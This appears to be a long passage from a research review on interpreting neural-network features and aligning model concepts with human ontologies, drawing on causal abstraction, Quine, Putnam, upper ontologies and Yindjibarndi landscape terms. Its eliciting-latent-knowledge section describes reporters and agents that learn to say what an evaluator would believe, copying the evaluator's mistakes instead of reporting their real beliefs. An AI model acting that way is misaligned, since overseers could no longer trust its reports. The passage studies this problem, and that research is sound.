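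Some new passages might have failed to activate a feature because they didn't resemble its original examples. To check this, human judges compared some of the new passages with the examples without knowing where each passage came from. They rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. Most of the failures therefore seem to be due to the features rather than the passages.

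Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million. Tian and colleagues found the same decline in smaller SAEs of seven kinds, including a Matryoshka design. Feature absorption is one known cause. A larger dictionary may include more concepts, but each feature tends to miss more instances of its own concept.

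These averages may make the situation look better than it is. Tian and colleagues excluded 79% of the features they sampled from the largest SAE because the features were too rare or became inactive when the examples were shortened. The new passages also resembled known examples, but a label such as "academic papers" covers much more, including papers in Japanese and arguments about a rejected manuscript.

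### Good labels for networks that have learned nothing

A label can be accurate and still reveal nothing about what a model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models and on versions of the same models with random weights. They had a language model write labels for 100 features from each SAE. To score a label, they showed the language model passages with certain words marked and asked it which markings fitted the label.

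For the larger models, the labels scored about as well when the network was random as when it was trained, but for the smallest models, they scored lower when it was random. Heap and colleagues ran a control in which a word had a new random input vector each time it occurred. Labels for this control scored near chance, so the test does not give every set of labels a high score.

A likely explanation is that a random network still responds to each word consistently. Its activations for "paper" resemble one another, so an SAE can find a feature for that word, and the label "the word 'paper'" correctly describes it. Heap and colleagues measured how many different words each feature responded to. Features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of words, while those in random models mostly responded to one word or a few. This fits Simon and Zou's result with shuffled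 protein models, whose features tracked amino acids but no biological concepts.

Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score can't show that SAEs succeed on trained models, though they don't conclude that SAEs fail. They recommend comparing every such score with one from a random network. Accurate reconstruction isn't enough to show success either. In a test on artificial data with known features, Korznikov and colleagues found that three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

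### Testing a whole algorithm

Testing one label at a time also misses how concepts work together. *Causal abstraction* tests a set of labels jointly by comparing the network with a human-readable algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes the method as a common language for research on the mechanisms inside networks. The method needs an algorithm with named variables, a map between those variables and the network's activations, and a series of swaps. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025), a network implements an algorithm if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

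Suppose a small network adds up the marks that a paper receives from Ana ($a$), Ben ($b$) and the chair ($c$). The hypothesis is that it first adds the two reviewers' marks to get a subtotal $R$, and then adds the chair's mark. Inside, the network has two neurons,

$$u = a + b + c, \qquad v = a + b - c,$$

and its output is $u$. Neither neuron equals the reviewers' subtotal, but a simple map recovers it:

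$$R = \frac{u+v}{2}, \qquad c = \frac{u-v}{2}.$$

To test the hypothesis, take the value of $R$ from one paper and put it into the calculation for another:

| | Marks ($a$, $b$, $c$) | $R$ | $c$ | $u$ | $v$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First paper | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Second paper | 5, 4, 2 | 9 | 2 | 11 | 7 | 11 |
| First paper with the second's $R$ | | 9 | 3 | 12 | 6 | 12 |

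The algorithm predicts 9 + 3 = 12, and the network outputs 12. Swapping the whole neuron $u$ would have given 11, and swapping $v$ would have left the output at 6. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps that produce the predicted output, which here is 100%.

The test can also reject an algorithm. A rival hypothesis is that the network first adds Ben's mark and the chair's to get a subtotal $T$, and then adds Ana's. This always gives the right total. But the marks (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) produce identical activations, although $T$ is 5 for the first and 4 for the second. No map can recover $T$ from these two neurons, so the test rejects this hypothesis.

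If we add a third neuron, $w = a - b$, that has no effect on the output, we can work out all three marks and $T$ from the activations. If we then put the second paper's $T$, which is 6, into the first paper and keep Ana's and Ben's marks at 1 and 2, the rival algorithm predicts 1 + 6 = 7. Converting back to neurons gives $u = 7$, so the output is also 7. Both algorithms now pass every possible swap, using maps that involve only weighted sums, so we can no longer use the test to choose between them.

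Trained networks usually require a map of this kind because they seldom store a variable in a single neuron. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation ("same" or "different"). Researchers suspected that it first compared the objects within each pair, then compared the two results. They couldn't match these steps to separate groups of neurons, but they found a match after rotating the activation space.

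### When the map does the work

In that example, the map is a rotation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if there is no limit on how complicated the map can be, then under certain conditions any network that solves a task can be mapped perfectly onto any algorithm for that task.

Two of the conditions explain most of the result. Different inputs must produce different activations at every layer, so that the network never loses information about the input, and every layer must have some activations that lead to each possible output. (The other conditions are that the inputs are countable and that the algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers.) The map can then work roughly like a lookup table. It identifies the input from the activations and assigns the values the algorithm's variables would have for that input. After a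 swap, it selects activations that lead to the output the algorithm predicts. The idle neuron in the marks example plays a similar role on a small scale by preserving the information that the rival algorithm needs.

Sutter and colleagues confirmed the danger in experiments. In one task, Juana and Kristi find something, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to supply the name "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order in which the names appear. With a flexible map, interchange accuracy reached 100% even on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task, so much of the ability must have come from the map. This result goes beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task.

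Philosophers had raised a version of this problem before. As Geiger and colleagues recount, Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued against loose definitions of what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. If almost any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, the claim that a brain or computer carries out a particular computation becomes trivial.

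### Many explanations of one small network

The same problem can arise without elaborate maps. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found it in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One of these networks has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be computed in several ways, for example as "either, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Someone asking which way the network uses would expect one answer.

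Méloux and colleagues first searched for parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own, and found 85. On average, the neurons in each part could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways. The researchers then took two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network where each might be implemented. Both algorithms passed the interchange test perfectly, with a total of 159 different mappings across the two.

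As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but the decline levelled off after about four gates.

XOR on two inputs is an extreme case because it has only four basic inputs, which gives the tests little chance to separate rival explanations. A language model handles a vast range of text, which might rule out many more explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that larger models could avoid this problem, but argue that someone needs to demonstrate it. When they trained a larger network to recognise handwritten zeros and ones, its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

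### Quine on translation and Putnam on reference

These experiments have a philosophical ancestor in W. V. O. Quine's argument about translation, which *Word learning under infinite uncertainty* (2014) traces to Quine's book of 1960. It runs as follows:

1. A linguist with no dictionary hears speakers of an unknown language use "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears.
2. Whenever a rabbit is present, so is an undetached part of a rabbit, and so is a brief stage in a rabbit's life.
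3. The translations "rabbit", "rabbit part" and "rabbit stage" therefore fit exactly the same occasions, and pointing at more rabbits will never separate them.
4. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate "is the same as". Translating it instead as "belongs to the same animal as" makes "rabbit part" fit again.

Quine concluded that the evidence doesn't determine a single correct translation. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) compares the linguist with engineers who try to work out what a machine's internal categories stand for. *Concept Alignment* (2024) raises the same doubt about whether ChatGPT's words express the concepts its users have in mind. If a feature is active on every mention of a rabbit and on nothing else, "rabbit", "rabbit part" and "rabbit stage" all have perfect precision and recall as labels, because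 the tests compare sets of inputs and all three labels pick out the same set.

Putnam's permutation argument, from the 1981 book *Reason, Truth and History*, concerns reference in any language, including one's own. A tiny world is enough to show how it works:

1. The world contains Ana, Ben and the paper P17. Ana wrote P17, and nobody wrote anything else, so "Ana wrote P17" is true.
2. Choose a reshuffling $\pi$ of the objects. Let it send Ana to Ben, Ben to P17, and P17 to Ana.
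3. Reinterpret every word accordingly. "Ana" now refers to Ben, "P17" refers to Ana, and "wrote" now holds between Ben and Ana and no other pair.
4. "Ana wrote P17" is still true, because

$$(x, y) \in \mathrm{wrote} \iff (\pi(x), \pi(y)) \in \pi(\mathrm{wrote}).$$

5. Every other sentence keeps its truth value for the same reason. The reshuffling can be repeated for every possible situation, so even a complete list of which sentences are true in which situations doesn't fix what the words refer to.

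Putnam argued that we can't rule out other interpretations by saying that "Ana" refers to Ana because Ana causes people to use the name, since the word "causes" can be reinterpreted along with the others.

Putnam's argument raises a problem for aligning a model's concepts with human ones by their relations alone, because an ontology's axioms stay true when its terms are reassigned to different things in a way that preserves those relations. But it doesn't show that the labels in a feature dictionary can be reassigned and stay correct. If someone swapped the labels "bridges" and "rabbits" and left English unchanged, both labels would fail when tested on a text. The swapped labels would be correct only if the meanings of ordinary English words changed too, and that would affect conversations between people just as much.

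Quine's rival labels are also fairly harmless for many practical purposes. Someone who uses a rabbit feature to find texts about rabbits will get the same results whichever of the three labels is right. Labels such as "academic papers" and "text in a scholarly tone" are more dangerous, because they can predict the same results on every test so far but different results on later inputs.

### Restricting the maps

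People learn words even though every word has endless possible meanings. *Word learning under infinite uncertainty* showed mathematically that a learner can succeed if it ranks some meanings as more plausible than others, and showed how weak that ranking can be. This presumably works for children because they and their parents find similar meanings plausible. Nobody knows how far people and language models agree on which meanings are plausible.

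A similar solution is to allow only simple maps between a network and an algorithm. This assumes that networks represent concepts in simple ways, usually as directions in the space of activations. Some evidence supports this assumption. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments on names, linear maps came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own. But Geiger and colleagues cite small networks that store a symbol's position in a sequence as the size of a vector, which no linear map can separate out. As of 2025, they knew of no pretrained large language model that represented a causal variable non-linearly.

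Geiger and colleagues also give a reason to prefer simple algorithms even when they fit slightly less well. Suppose a feature for academic papers is active on a press release. The label may be wrong, or the model may have mistaken the press release for a paper. An interpreter who always changes the label to fit the activations ("academic papers and this press release") can never find the model mistaken. To say that a model has misrepresented something, the interpreter has to keep a simple account of the concept and accept that the model sometimes departs from it.

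Simple maps can still mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that no competent English speaker follows, in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one, as in "the woman next to the counter are". They found a linear map under which the language model Pythia-1b seemed to follow this rule. Swapping the mapped variable between sentences changed the model's preference from "is" to "are".

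A simplified version of the trick uses two numbers. Let $g$ be the subject's gender (−1 for masculine, 1 for feminine) and let $n$ control the verb (negative for singular, positive for plural). In the model, $g$ does not affect $n$, so "the man" and "the woman" both have $n = -1$ and take a singular verb. Now suppose the map describes the activations by $g$ and the difference $n - g$, and a swap changes $g$ while holding the difference fixed. For "the man", $n - g$ is 0, so changing $g$ from −1 to 1 forces $n$ to become 1. The verb becomes plural because the map has created a link between gender and verb number that the model doesn't have.

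The same thing can happen with a hypothesis more plausible than the rule about women and plural verbs. One proposed account of how Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers includes a variable for whether to carry a one. Sutter and colleagues found a linear map under which swapping this variable changed the tens digit as predicted. When they removed the two directions that the map used, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so it seems not to need them. It might still normally use them, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Sutter and colleagues suspect that an SAE could also combine two unrelated directions in a single feature, which would then pass tests of both when it is active and what it does.

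### Requiring more of the tests

Testing a map on new inputs should expose one that works like a lookup table. In the task with Juana and Kristi, the flexible maps did well on new sentences with familiar names, but accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing. This is a good reason to distrust those maps. The test works only if the new inputs differ from the old ones in a way that matters, and an experimenter who doesn't yet know how a map might fail has to guess what to vary. The maps in *Parasite Features* also worked on sentences that Sutter and colleagues had held back from training.

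Interventions give stronger evidence than activations alone, provided they leave the network in a state it could have reached by itself and act through connections it normally uses. The gender example breaks the second condition. Combining different interventions is one safeguard, because swapping a feature's value shows whether the feature can control the behaviour, while removing it helps to show whether the model needs it. Sutter and colleagues also checked where the original sentences lay in the space the map had found. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, sentences with singular subjects already lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and those with plural subjects lay in the plural region. For the false rule about gender, the sentences about men and women lay apart from each other, but both in a region that left the verb unchanged.

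*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets a stricter standard, under which an explanation is faithful only to the extent that it matches the model's activations at every layer as well as its outputs. This standard would exclude many of the rival explanations for the XOR network if they involve different intermediate steps. It also assumes that the network contains an explanation to be found. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that it does, and they conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalize well.

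Some rival mappings may not need to be ruled out. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Two accounts of a network might be related in the same way. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a formal criterion for when two interpretations are equivalent, which could help separate real disagreements from differences in notation. Méloux and colleagues also consider a pragmatic view, on which an explanation only has to let people predict and control the network.

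Even on the pragmatic view, an interpreter has to find out whether two labels predict the same things. A sensible test of "academic papers" against "text in a scholarly tone" would include a casual message about a rejected manuscript and a cake recipe written in the style of a journal article. If the feature is active on the recipe and inactive on the message, "academic papers" is the wrong label, even if it fitted the original examples well.

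## What can be mapped when there is no shared conceptualization?

Someone who tests the label "academic papers" against "text in a scholarly tone" is choosing between concepts that people already have. If a model divides up its inputs in some other way, both labels may be wrong. Knowledge engineers face a milder form of this problem when two human groups divide up a subject differently. They usually try to agree on the most general categories first, hoping that agreement on the rest will follow.

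### Upper ontologies

An *upper ontology* is a vocabulary of general categories, such as object, event, quality and part, meant to cover every subject. Groups that write specialised ontologies put their own classes under these categories. Ideally, each specialised ontology would then need only one mapping, to the upper ontology.

Several upper ontologies are available. Cyc, which began in 1984 as an attempt to give programs common sense, has grown to about 300,000 concepts. SUMO (Suggested Upper Merged Ontology) combines several earlier proposals. DOLCE (Descriptive Ontology for Linguistic and Cognitive Engineering) follows the distinctions people make in language and thought. Basic Formal Ontology (BFO), which Barry Smith and others designed for scientific data, has only about 34 categories. None has displaced the others. Even the international standard for such ontologies, ISO 21838, includes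 three: BFO, DOLCE and the newer TUpper.

They compete partly because they disagree about very simple things. *Foundational ontologies in action* (2022) compares how the developers of seven upper ontologies modelled the same everyday situations. One of these is a flower that is red in summer and brown in autumn:

| Upper ontology | What "red" refers to | How the flower's own colour relates to it |
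|---|---|---|
| BFO, GFO | a universal, which all red things have in common | is an instance of it |
| DOLCE | a region in a space of colours | lies within it |
| UFO | a class | is a member of it |
| YAMATO | a colour value | is identical to it |
| GUM | a quality | the flower has no separate colour of its own |
| TUpper | nothing, since colours are not entities | not applicable |

Another example is a school class whose teacher resigns before the holidays and whose new teacher starts afterwards, which leaves the role vacant in between. In BFO, a role exists only while someone fills it. DOLCE and YAMATO treat a role as a concept, which can exist while nobody fills it. A program that counted vacant reviewer positions at a conference would therefore find them under DOLCE or YAMATO but have nothing to count under BFO.

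Adopting a single upper ontology doesn't guarantee agreement either. The project behind the comparison began because knowledge engineers who used the same upper ontology for the same topic could still produce models that contradicted each other.

BFO and DOLCE both date from about 2001, and their designers knew each other well. Guarino (2017), in *BFO and DOLCE*, recalls that the two teams agreed several times that an alignment would be useful but never started one. DOLCE's designers judge a distinction by whether it matches the way people talk about a subject, whereas BFO's designers ask whether it exists in reality. As a result, according to *Toward a systematic conflict resolution framework for ontologies*, DOLCE has categories for stuff (such as wood) and for concepts, while BFO has neither. The two ontologies have moved closer on some points. For example, Guarino notes that BFO now treats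 a rose's colour much as DOLCE does, as something that belongs to that rose and can change.

Large organizations have also chosen differently. In February 2024, data officers for the US defence department and intelligence agencies agreed to use BFO as a baseline standard (Gambini, 2024). For a British programme to connect digital models of infrastructure, Construction Innovation Hub's *A survey of Top-Level Ontologies* (2020) examined the alternatives and found that only a few stated their basic commitments explicitly. Digital Twin Hub's *The Approach to Develop the Foundation Data Model* (2021) then shortlisted four, all of which treat objects as extended in time as well as in space. BFO instead treats a person as an object that lasts through time, and puts events and processes in a separate category. Both language models in *Consistency Is Not Coherence* failed to handle this disagreement.

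In *Foundational Ontologies*, Keet and Khan (2022) think the choice of foundational ontology probably matters little to someone building a specialised ontology, as long as they use one and understand it. That seems right within a single project. Two projects that chose differently still have to align their foundational ontologies, and the hardest disagreements will be there.

### Words that divide a landscape differently

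Agreement on the most general concepts can also leave the more specific ones as different as before. *Ontology, Natural Language, and Information Systems* (Mark, Kuhn and colleagues, 2003) gives an example from Yindjibarndi, a language of northwestern Australia. Two of the researchers collected landscape terms from dictionaries, then showed photographs to speakers in the town of Roebourne and asked what kinds of feature they could see.

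English mainly separates flowing water from still water, and fresh from salt. Yindjibarndi separates water that is there all year from water that comes and goes, which makes sense in a dry country:

| Yindjibarndi | Meaning | Relation to the nearest English word |
|---|---|---|
| yinda | permanent pool | narrower than "pool" |
| thula | temporary or seasonal pool | narrower than "pool" |
| jinbi | permanent spring and the trickle that flows from it | overlaps with "spring" |
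| yijirdi | temporary spring and its trickle | overlaps with "spring" |
| marnda | most hills, and all mountains, ridges and ranges | overlaps with "hill" |
| bargu | small hill | probably narrower than "hill" |

The Yindjibarndi word for a pool depends on whether the pool dries up, so a program cannot translate "pool" without that information. Marnda covers both hills and mountains, so treating it as equivalent to "hill" would make every mountain a hill. Mark and colleagues conclude that an ontology built from the meanings of words has the same Tower of Babel problem as the languages it came from. Their results were preliminary, but later work supports them. Turk's *Ethnophysiography* reports that most basic landscape terms in Yindjibarndi and in Diné, a language of the southwestern United States, have no one-to-one equivalent in English.

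The two languages seem to agree on broader categories, such as water and land, or raised and hollow ground. An upper ontology could therefore cover both languages, but it would not help translate "pool".

Mark and colleagues suggest using the landscape itself as the link. A database would record physical facts about each feature, such as its size, its shape and when it holds water, and rules would then supply the word for each language. In the notation for complex correspondences, one such rule might be

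$$\mathrm{Yinda} \equiv \mathrm{Pool} \sqcap \exists\,\mathrm{holdsWater}.\mathrm{AllYear}.$$

The rule can separate yinda from thula only if somebody has recorded how long the water lasts. The official topographic maps of the area use western categories, so they may mark a pool without including this information. Finding the boundary between marnda and bargu needs further fieldwork, in which speakers sort enough real hills to show where it lies. Even a perfect set of rules would omit something that mattered to the speakers, who often said that they refer to important places by proper names and seldom by a general term.

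### Align to the world, or record what people think?

Using the landscape as the link fits the view of ontology that Smith has defended for many years. Smith (2004), in *Beyond Concepts*, argues that an ontology for natural science should describe *universals*, the kinds and properties that things really share, and leave concepts out of it. The main arguments are these:

1. If an ontology only records a conceptualization, as Gruber's definition has it, nobody can say why one ontology is better than another. A record of a mistaken belief would be as good as a record of a true one.
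2. "A lytic vacuole is a vacuole" looks like a fact about parts of cells. If ontologies describe concepts, it becomes a fact about how some group of people uses two words.
3. Some relations make no sense between concepts. The coccyx is part of the spine, but the concept of a coccyx isn't part of the concept of a spine.
4. People can know things only by means of their own minds, but it doesn't follow that they know only their own concepts. Smith borrows a comparison from the philosopher David Stove: people can eat oysters only by means of their own digestion, and they still eat oysters.

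On this view, two groups should align both their ontologies to the world, and where the ontologies disagree, at least one may have to change. Smith also defines subsumption more strictly than most engineers do. "A is a B" holds only if a scientific law requires anything that belongs to A at some time to belong to B at that time. "Dog in Leipzig" and "dog" fail this test, although every dog in Leipzig is a dog.

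The argument works best where science has found clear kinds, such as whales or enzymes. It helps less with categories such as hills. Whether a pool dries up in summer is a fact about the world, but no law of nature sets the height at which a hill becomes a mountain. Smith limits the thesis to natural science and accepts that fields such as law and commerce deal with things people have created by agreement. In those fields, an ontology can even change what it describes. Iliadis found from interviews and historical research that ontologies such as BFO come out of long deliberation between institutions, and argues that they help shape social life when they classify data about people.

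Guarino avoids the dispute about realism by treating an ontology as a way to make people's assumptions explicit so that their systems can work together, whether or not those assumptions are scientifically accurate. Kuhn takes a similar position in *Ontology of landscape in language*, treating an ontology as constraints on how people may interpret a vocabulary. These constraints can be as loose or as fine as the task requires, so an ontology can partially describe a concept such as marnda.

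For a model's features, the two views can lead to different conclusions from the same evidence. Simon and Zou found a protein feature that was active on a pattern missing from the Swiss-Prot database. A realist would say that the feature was right and the database incomplete. The realist view is less useful for a CLIP feature that covers swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables. Nothing in nature unites these, so a good scientific ontology would have no class for them, but an accurate description of CLIP needs one. Aligning the model to the world makes sense for someone who wants to learn about proteins, but predicting how the model will behave requires its own conceptualization, including its mistakes.

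### Davidson on untranslatable schemes

All of these writers assume that two groups can have different conceptualizations. Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that the idea falls apart if one takes it far enough. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People whose languages can be translated into each other may share a conceptual scheme, so a truly different scheme would need a language that we cannot translate.
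2. Suppose we can translate none of it. We would then need some other reason to think that the speakers have a scheme at all. One could say that their sentences are mostly true, or that they fit the evidence. But we have no grasp of what it is for a foreign sentence to be true apart from saying, in our own words, what it means.
3. Suppose instead that we can translate most of it. To do that, we have to assume that the speakers are right about most everyday things. If some disagreement is left over, it could be a difference in concepts or just a difference in beliefs, and nothing settles which.

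For instance, if a Yindjibarndi speaker calls a low rise marnda, they may use the word more widely than the dictionary does, or they may have misjudged the height. Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998) summarises Davidson's conclusion as a denial that we can make any good sense of the idea that different peoples or periods conceptualize the world differently.

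The landscape terms are not a counterexample to Davidson's argument, because Mark and colleagues explained all six in English. English has no single word for any of them, which is a problem for databases but not for the argument. The argument also allows a language to grow, as English does when a reader learns from this report how to use "yinda", a word most English speakers don't know.

Philosophers disagree about how far Davidson's argument reaches. Thomas Nagel objected in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that people with a permanent mental age of nine would be unable to understand many truths, and that the rest of humanity might be in the same position relative to some other mind. The argument is also hard to apply to a model's features, because it relies on an interpreter assuming that most of what a speaker asserts is true, and directions in a model's activations are not assertions. Even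 if a feature could be translated, the translation might be too long to use. If the shortest correct description ran to 500 pages, knowing that it was possible in principle wouldn't help an overseer.

### Questions about things the model may not represent

This matters most when a model knows something that people can't check. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem in the 2021 report *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Their main example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. People watch the vault through cameras, but a thief could take the diamond and leave a convincing picture of it in front of a camera. A *predictor* network forecasts what the cameras will show, and to do this well it probably has to represent what is really happening in the room. A second network, the *reporter*, reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond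 still there?"

People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer, and two different kinds of reporter would do well on those cases. A *direct translator* finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the cameras would believe and reports that. The two give the same answers until someone makes the cameras show something false.

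*Ontology mismatch* makes the direct translator harder to get. A person thinks of the diamond as one solid object in one place. The predictor may have no variable for the diamond, and may instead track materials, forces and light in a way nobody has named. The direct translator then has to assemble an answer from many variables and settle cases that the human concept leaves open, such as whether a diamond cut in half is still "there". Christiano, Cotra and Xu point out that the translator becomes more complicated as the mismatch grows, while the human simulator doesn't. A training method that favors simple reporters could therefore produce the human simulator.

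### An impossibility result that assumes away the mismatch

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned part of this problem into a theorem. They represent an agent's beliefs as a causal model $\mathcal{M}^A$, a set of variables with probabilities and arrows for what influences what. An answer $y$ to a question about a variable $Y$ is *truthful* if $Y$ really has that value. It is *honest* if the agent considers no other value more likely:

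$$\Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = y \mid \text{observations}) \;\ge\; \Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = \hat{y} \mid \text{observations}) \quad \text{for every } \hat{y}.$$

One of their examples is an agent that learns to say whether a piece of code is correct, with a human engineer as the evaluator. The argument has four steps:

1. The engineer rewards an answer that agrees with the engineer's own best guess.
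2. On the training examples the engineer is always right. A capable agent that reports its beliefs and one that predicts the engineer's verdict then give the same answers and earn the same reward.
3. Outside training there is some code with faults too subtle for the engineer. There, the two agents differ.
4. If the training method has no preference among agents that perform equally well in training, it may produce the one that predicts the engineer. Friedl and colleagues call this agent the *evaluation simulator*.

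The theorem shows that this can happen but doesn't give a probability. A stronger companion result shows that if the engineer's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable agent will be the evaluation simulator, because copying the mistakes earns more reward than avoiding them.

Both results concern training that depends only on what the agent does. Friedl and colleagues suggest further work on feedback from interpretability methods. But to reward an agent for reporting its real beliefs, a method would first have to identify those beliefs inside the agent, which requires a good mapping for at least the concepts they involve.

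The proofs also assume that the agent's model has the same variables as the real environment, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out ontology mismatch. If $Y$ is not among the variables in $\mathcal{M}^A$, the probabilities in the formula that defines honesty don't exist, so no answer counts as honest or dishonest.

Suppose a model of a river basin represents rainfall, rock and water depth, and someone asks it whether a certain pool is a yinda. The model may hold enough information to answer without having any belief on the matter. One engineer could write a rule that computes "yinda" from the model's variables, but another could write a different rule that agrees with the first on every pool so far and disagrees on the next. So the theorem describes the favourable case, in which the developer and the agent at least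 divide up the world in the same way.

### The argument that concepts converge

Perhaps the mismatch will be small. John Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* holds that very different minds will arrive at many of the same concepts, because the world makes certain summaries useful to anyone who has to predict it. Wentworth and David Lorell gave a mathematical version in *Natural Latents* (2025). Two observers see the same two sets of data, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and agree on how probable every outcome is. They explain the data with different hidden variables, $\Lambda$ and $\Lambda'$. Two conditions guarantee a translation:

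$$X_1 \perp X_2 \mid \Lambda, \qquad \Lambda' = f(X_1) = g(X_2).$$

The condition on $\Lambda$ is that once its value is known, $X_1$ gives no further information about $X_2$. The condition on $\Lambda'$ is that it can be worked out from either set of data alone, as $f(X_1)$ or as $g(X_2)$. For any fixed value of $\Lambda$, $f(X_1)$ and $g(X_2)$ are independent but always equal, which is possible only if neither varies. Each value of $\Lambda$ therefore comes with a single value of $\Lambda'$, so a function translates $\Lambda$ into $\Lambda'$.

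For example, suppose a coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and is tossed 2,000 times. Either half of the tosses is enough to identify the kind of coin almost with certainty, so the kind of coin can serve as $\Lambda'$. Another observer may describe the coin quite differently, but if that description accounts for everything the two halves have in common, it must contain the information about which kind of coin it is. Wentworth and Lorell show that the result also holds under small departures from the exact conditions.

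This is a reason for optimism, but the theorem covers only concepts that leave evidence in several separate places. A committee's decision to accept a paper, for example, might leave only one line in one file. The theorem also requires the two observers to make the same predictions, yet people are most interested in a model's concepts where the model predicts better than they do. And it shows that a translation exists, not that anyone can find it or that it will be short.

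In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola make the related argument that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from pictures or text. In one test, they compared each picture's nearest neighbours in an image model with its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model. The two lists overlapped more for more capable language models, but the best score was only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. Huh and colleagues left open whether that is a lot or a little.

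Later results are mixed. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha and colleagues translated text embeddings from one model's space into another's without training on matched pairs. The translations reached cosine similarities of up to 0.92 with the correct embeddings, which would be very hard to explain if the two spaces had unrelated shapes. However, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić showed that common measures of similarity rise with network size even when there is no real agreement. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remained. If that is right, two models may both place hens next to roosters but organise the animal kingdom as a whole differently.

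Convergence of this kind also does not amount to a shared list of concepts. Paulo and Belrose's sparse autoencoders shared only 30% to 42% of their features, even though they were trained on activations from the same layer of the same model. All these studies also compare models with other models, and since the models mostly learned from text and photographs that people produced, their agreement could come from the human data.

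AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, avoids this last problem because it learned only by playing against itself. Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) that simple classifiers could detect many human chess concepts in its activations. This is good evidence that a network can learn human concepts without human examples, at least in a game whose rules people wrote. The study did not establish what the rest of AlphaZero's activations represent.

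### New words for a model's concepts

If a model has concepts that no human word fits, people could coin new words for them, as John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025). A researcher who labels a feature "deception" may read more into the feature than is there, because the word already has a human meaning. A new word has no earlier meaning to cause this mistake. It can also be more detailed than a vague label but less detailed than a list of activations, and people can reuse it in many conversations.

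Hewitt and colleagues add an invented word to a language model's vocabulary. Like any other word, it has an embedding, the list of numbers the model receives as input for that word. Training adjusts only these numbers, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, until a request containing the new word produces the desired kind of response. They made one word that controls the length of answers and another that makes repeated answers more varied.

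Hewitt, Oyvind Tafjord, Geirhos and Kim took this further in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025). They trained new words for flattery, wrong answers and several more complicated concepts, then asked the model what each word meant. To check its answer, they replaced the word in a request with the model's description of it, which should lead to the same behavior if the description is good. This is a better test than asking whether the description sounds sensible, since some that worked did not. One model connected a word for very short answers with "lack", and asking for a "lack" answer did produce shorter answers. Hewitt and colleagues call such pairs *machine-only synonyms*.

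Most of these words stand for concepts that the researchers chose beforehand, such as brevity, so the experiments mainly show that people can teach a model a word for a human concept. The machine-only synonyms come closer to the opposite case, because they reveal a connection between two words that exists for the model but not for English speakers. The new words are also known only by their effect on the model's behaviour, and a word that reliably shortens answers might have other effects that nobody has looked for.

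### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to transfer concepts from the game-playing system AlphaZero to people. They searched its activations for directions that distinguish the lines of play it chooses from the ones it rejects, then kept only the concepts that were teachable and new. A concept was teachable if a weaker version of AlphaZero improved on positions it hadn't seen after training on examples of the concept. It was new if directions taken from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than directions taken from human games.

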